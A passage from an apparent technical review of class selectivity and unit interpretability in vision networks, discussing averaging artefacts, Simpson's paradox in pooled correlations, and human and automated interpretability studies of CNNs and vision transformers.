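| 7 | 0.70 | 2 × 512 = 1,024 | 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 |
| Average over all channels | | 0.53 | 0.49 |

ResNet-18 looks more selective on average, although no module differs in selectivity between the networks. The last module, which is selective, has 53% of the channels in ResNet-18 but only 41% in ResNet-50, where module 6 has many more blocks. ResNet-50 is also more accurate, so someone comparing only the averages might conclude that lower selectivity goes with higher accuracy.

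*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) averages within each layer first and then across layers, which mostly solves this problem. This method gives 0.40 for ResNet-18 and 0.39 for ResNet-50 when applied to the block outputs. The small difference remains because the networks have different numbers of blocks in each module. Averaging over the modules gives exactly 0.40 for both.

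Width causes this distortion only when some layers widen more than others. ResNet-50 has four times as many channels as ResNet-34 in every module and the same number of blocks, so both would average 0.49. Tripling the width of only AlexNet's last convolutional layer raises that layer's share of the convolutional units from 19% to 41%. If the last layer is the most selective, the average selectivity over all units will rise even if no layer becomes more selective.

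### When pooling reverses a trend

Correct averages can still be misleading if a researcher combines networks from different families. Suppose there are two architectures, with three networks of each:

| Family | Mean SI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 70% |
| First | 0.48 | 72% |
| First | 0.46 | 74% |
| Second | 0.60 | 80% |
| Second | 0.58 | 82% |
| Second | 0.56 | 84% |

Within each family, the more selective networks are less accurate, with a correlation of −1. Across all six networks, the correlation is positive (Pearson about 0.81, Spearman 0.54) because the second family is both more selective and more accurate, and this difference outweighs the trend within each family.

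This is Simpson's paradox again, caused here by pooling families of networks, as it was by pooling layers in the ablation studies. Both correlations are correct, but the pooled one describes what happens when someone switches from one architecture to the other, while the one within each family describes what happens when the architecture stays the same. Neither shows that changing the SI would change accuracy.

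Researchers studying other predictors of generalisation have met the same problem in real networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They tested how well each of about 40 measures, such as the size of the weights, predicted the generalisation gap.

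They calculated Kendall's τ between each measure and the gap in two ways. One calculation pooled all the networks. The other used small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. If $\psi_i$ is the average τ over all the groups that differ only in setting $i$, and there are $n$ settings, the controlled score is

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i$$

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference between pooled τ and $\Psi$ with an imaginary measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its pooled τ would be 0.362, which could be mistaken for a modest success, but its $\Psi$ would be only 0.11. Pooling would also inflate the τ of a selectivity score that rose with depth.

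For some real measures, the relation with the generalisation gap changed direction depending on what was varied. One such measure was based on the margin, which is how far a network's score for the right class exceeds its highest score for any other class. Theory suggests that networks with small margins have large generalisation gaps. They did when depth varied (τ = 0.76), but the relation reversed when the dropout rate varied (τ = −0.59). The pooled τ was 0.12, which describes neither case.

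Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a full reversal. They analysed about 150 networks from a 2020 contest on predicting how well networks generalise. The organisers had grouped the networks by depth, and within a group mainly the training settings varied. Martin and Mahoney calculated two measures from the weights alone, using the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix. These eigenvalues describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. One measure is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers. The other is the average exponent $\alpha$ of a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$, fitted to the distribution of the larger eigenvalues.

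Among networks that classified photographs of house numbers, the first measure rose with test accuracy within groups of equal depth but fell with accuracy when networks of all depths were pooled. The second measure fell with accuracy within the groups and rose with it in the pooled data. A set of VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed no reversal, and some of the trends within groups were weak. Pooling therefore doesn't always reverse a trend, but the pooled correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

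Martin and Mahoney conclude that the first measure mainly tracks large changes in architecture, while the second mainly tracks training settings. It isn't clear which measure the SI would resemble. The SI could rise with accuracy when depth varies but fall as accuracy rises when the learning rate varies, or the reverse.

### What a fair comparison needs

A good experiment would vary depth and width separately, for example by training one architecture at three depths and three widths with ten random seeds for each combination, making 90 networks in all. Every layer should widen by the same factor, and the end of the network should stay the same.

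All the networks should learn the same classes from the same images, because the number of classes directly changes the SI and the content of the images changes which detectors appear. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. Units can also switch concepts when the task changes. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their original concept, and one unit switched from detecting white dogs to waterfalls.

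Either all the networks should use batch normalisation or none should. Training the whole set both ways would be better, because it would show whether the effect of depth or width depends on batch normalisation.

Studies should report selectivity for each layer or module instead of as one average. Comparing modules with feature maps of the same size would also avoid the distortion from averaging over larger or smaller maps. For concept detectors, the total number of detectors, the number of unique concepts they detect and the share of units that detect any concept are all useful, because width affects each differently.

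Each SI also needs a chance level for comparison. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) adapts the SI to networks that estimate how far away each part of a scene is. It measures whether a unit prefers a particular range of distances, then calculates the score expected from a unit with random responses. In a classifier, recalculating the SI with shuffled class labels would give such a baseline for each unit. Comparing each SI with its baseline would show whether a wider or deeper network has more class-specific units or just noisier averages.

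Several seeds are necessary because differences in accuracy can be small. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which could be as large as the real differences between networks that vary only in their seeds. Jiang and colleagues show how much small differences matter by using the true generalisation gaps, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, as a predictor. This nearly perfect predictor had a τ of only 0.36 among networks that differed in width, compared with 0.72 for depth. A weak correlation between the SI and accuracy across widths could therefore simply mean that width hardly changed accuracy.

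If the learning rate also varies, as it did in the 200 networks that Morcos and colleagues trained, researchers should include it in the grid so that they can compare networks with the same learning rate.

The networks also need a common rule for when to stop training. Jiang and colleagues stopped each network once its training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could predict generalisation. If every network trained for the same number of epochs, a deep network that learns slowly might differ from a shallow one in both selectivity and accuracy only because it had not finished training.

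Even this design can't fully separate the effect of selectivity from the effects of the settings. Widening a network might lower its SI and, for unrelated reasons, make it more accurate. To reduce this ambiguity, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure still helped predict which of two networks had the smaller gap after they accounted for up to two of the settings. The equivalent test here would check whether the more selective of two networks with the same depth and width tends to be more accurate.

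## Does the answer carry over to newer and larger vision models?

The largest recent comparisons of vision models measure how well people, or a program used in their place, can predict what activates a unit, not the SI. Results about this unit interpretability score apply to selectivity only if the two are correlated, and there are good reasons to think they often aren't.

### Predictable units and selective units

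Suppose a unit responds to vertical stripes, which are equally common in every class. Its SI is 0, but its interpretability score should be close to perfect, because anyone who has seen a few of the images that activate it most strongly can predict its response to a new one.

Suppose a unit responds equally to 50 unrelated classes out of 1,000 and to nothing else. Its SI is 950/1,048, or 0.91. But nine example images can show at most nine of those 50 classes, so a new image that activates the unit will usually come from a class missing from the examples. The examples would give people little help, and the interpretability score would be low.

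The two measures also use different images. The SI averages over every image in the test set. The interpretability scores below come from roughly the 200 images that activate a unit most and the 200 that activate it least, out of about 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

### Nine models, judged by people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine ImageNet classifiers. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some models trained only on ImageNet's million or so photographs, while two trained first on 400 million captioned images.

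They picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, thirty people each saw nine photographs that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, although the models' ImageNet accuracies ranged from about 60% to 85%. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When synthetic images replaced the example photographs in a second version of the test, people's scores did seem to fall as the models' ImageNet accuracy rose.

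Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically important. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it could easily have missed a small trend in either direction.

The 80% figure also applies only to the extremes of each unit's behaviour. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and people did much worse. The units that were easiest at the extremes weren't reliably the easiest in the harder test.

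They also checked whether units that are rarely active are easier to interpret. For each unit, they calculated the share of feature-map positions with no positive activation, and the share of images for which the whole map had none. Neither share was strongly related to the unit's interpretability. Sparseness isn't the same as class selectivity, but Gale and colleagues found that many units have a high SI because they are inactive for most images. The weak relationship is therefore some evidence that the SI would be a poor guide to interpretability too. Calculating the SI for the same units would settle the question with fairly little work, because the human ratings are public.

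### 835 models, judged by a program

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the human judges with a program. It uses DreamSim, a network trained to rate the similarity of two images as people would. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

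$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of new images.

Across units, this score correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings from 2023. Noise in those ratings would limit even an ideal measure to about 0.82. In a further test, the program picked the 42 easiest and 42 hardest unrated units in each of two models, and 236 new participants found the first group easy and the second hard, as predicted. The program is evidently a good substitute for people on this task, at least in the nine models with human ratings.

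Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, although Network Dissection had ranked it below VGG-16 and ResNet-152. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.55 (−0.59 in the plot).

Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models had a group of units that scored close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A model can therefore have a low average because more of its units are uninterpretable, not because all of them are harder to interpret.

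A correlation of −0.55 across 835 models is very unlikely to be chance, but it pools models that differ in architecture, training data and training recipe. Simpson's paradox could therefore affect it, just as it could affect a pooled correlation with the SI. The collection includes more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 trained differently, so a comparison within one architecture would be possible, but Zimmermann and colleagues give only the correlation over all the models. The mix of layers may also matter, because some designs have more normalisation layers, which scored slightly lower than convolutional ones.

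### Another early peak

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and scored its units after each epoch. The average score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to particular colours. It jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy rose. The project's web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), describes the decline as monotonic.

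Ranadive and colleagues found a similar-looking early peak in the SI, but the two peaks may have different causes. The SI rose in all four modules of ResNet-50, while the interpretability score rose mainly in the later layers and hardly changed in the earliest ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, because these reduce the loss quickly. For example, an image with blue in it is somewhat more likely to show a fish. They suggest that the network then replaces these simple features with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. The images that most activated a few units after the first and last epochs fit this account, but the scores of those units had fallen especially far.

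As with the SI, a correlation over a single training run doesn't show that increasing accuracy reduces interpretability. A better test would be to train networks to keep the score high and then compare their accuracy, much as Leavitt and Morcos did with the SI. This would need a version of the score that an optimiser can use, which Zimmermann and colleagues list as future work.

### Right answers by elimination

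The two-image test has a weakness that affects comparisons between models. A person can choose correctly by recognising what a unit does *not* respond to. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, the person can correctly pick the other image without understanding the strongly activating examples.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

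ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23 points above. However, ResNet-50 had less room to improve. It gained 23 of a possible 40 points (58%), and ViT-B/32 gained about 26 or 27 of a possible 46 (57–58%), so the two models tie on this calculation. The control shows that a three-point gap in the original test isn't meaningful, but it is weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

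The automated score has the same weakness. The expression in square brackets in its formula can be rearranged as

$$\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

and the second half depends only on the weakly activating examples. If those examples resemble each other, a unit can score well above 0.5 even if its strongest images have nothing in common. Whether this strengthens or weakens the correlation of −0.55 depends on whether accurate models have more or fewer such units, which isn't known.

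### More features than units

Another objection is that single units may be the wrong things to examine. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by overlapping them, which makes many units polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

Four units, for example, can represent six features if each feature activates its own pair of units. Each unit then responds to three unrelated features. A later layer can detect a feature by adding its two units, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. If an image contains only one feature, the result is 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. Superposition works best when each feature is rare, because the scheme fails when features often occur together. Two features that share no unit would switch on all four units, and all six detectors would then give 1.

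If the six features are six classes, each unit has an SI of 3/7, or 0.43, and the images that activate it most would come from three classes. The network can still classify perfectly, and each detector in the later layer has an SI of 1. Low scores for single units could therefore mean that several features share each unit, rather than that the features themselves are unselective or hard to understand. Similarly, mixing the units in the rotation experiment removed most concept detectors without changing accuracy.

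Superposition doesn't give a clear prediction for larger models. They have more units, so each feature could have its own, which was one reason Zimmermann and colleagues thought in 2023 that scale might help. But a more capable model may also represent more features. Their 2024 study found that wider layers within a network had higher interpretability scores, which fits the idea that extra units reduce overlap. This support is limited, because the correlation between relative width and score for convolutional and linear layers was only 0.26 across individual layers, although it was 0.94 across the averages of five groups of layers. Depth could also explain some of the correlation, because later layers tended to score higher and are often wider.

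A more direct approach would be to count polysemantic units in models of different sizes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automatic measures that could help, including one that measures whether a set of example images contains several distinct themes.

Researchers also try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much larger set of new values, only a few of which can be active at once. Each new value corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope that each direction represents a single concept.

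Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on two layers. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, the new features scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.85, they scored up to 0.92. The gap of nearly six points between the layers disappeared when the new features were compared instead of single units. Colin and colleagues conclude from their earlier work on convolutional networks that comparing single units can hide real differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others. The two-layer result illustrates this, though it covers only one layer from each model.

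### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues therefore used features from sparse autoencoders in their 2026 comparison. They trained one autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers, with ten times as many features as the layer had units. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from class labels. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images so that people can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions.

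The researchers also replaced the two-image test. Participants saw a feature's strongest images, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. This measures "localizability". Suppose the value at the clicked point is higher than a fraction $p$ of the new image's heatmap, and the heatmap's mean value is higher than a fraction $p_\mu$. The score is

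$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,(p - p_\mu)/(1 - p_\mu) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a click on a point of average activation scores 0.5. In a separate task, participants described the feature in words. A description's "plausibility" is its similarity to the feature's strongest images, as rated by another model. After quality checks, 377 participants remained.

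| Model | Training | Localizability (%) | Localizability with a second heatmap method (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 |

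ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP seem reliable. The gap between ViT-B and the best foundation model is less certain, because it shrinks from about 6 points to 1.4 when the researchers score the same clicks with a different heatmap method.

The localizability score also has problems. Random clicks would score $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.5 only if the mean value is also the median. For a feature concentrated in a small area, $p_\mu$ might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35, so the score puts concentrated features at a slight disadvantage. People also tend to click on the main object in a photograph, which could give a high score to any feature that responds to main objects, even if they don't understand the feature.

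Class selectivity could explain part of ViT-B's lead. Colin and colleagues tested the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, in a layer next to the class scores. In a model trained on class labels, those features may be close to class detectors, which people can easily locate and name. Measuring the features' SI would show whether they are.

The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the interpretability measures were −0.48 for localizability, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for how well participants' descriptions agreed. None was statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 720 ways to rank six models, 24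 (3.3%) give a correlation at least that strong, while 5.8% reach at least 0.83, the next lower value possible without ties. A rough 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of −0.48 runs from −0.93 to +0.54.

The estimates are close to the −0.55 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. If that were the true correlation, a sample of six would give a significant result only about one time in ten. The two studies measure different things, but their results don't conflict.

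The same threshold of 0.89 applies to the correlations that Colin and colleagues do report as significant. The strongest are with locality, which is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in one part of the image. Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility, both above the threshold. Its correlation with agreement was 0.82, which is below it. Colin and colleagues count this as significant because their *p*-value (0.048) is slightly too lenient for so few models. In the convolutional networks that Zimmermann and colleagues studied in 2023, units with more localised activation were no easier to interpret. The relation may therefore hold between models but not between the units of one model, or it may be specific to transformers or to the new tasks.

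These studies provide less evidence about size than about age and training method. ViT-B scored higher on localizability than the smaller ViT-S, but that is only one pair, and the other four models are all about as large as ViT-B. The largest model in the 2023 comparison had 89 million parameters. A vision transformer with 22 billion already existed, but it was left out because its weights weren't public. The collection of 835 models includes some larger ones, but its models differ in nearly everything else as well as size. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist or reverse at larger sizes.
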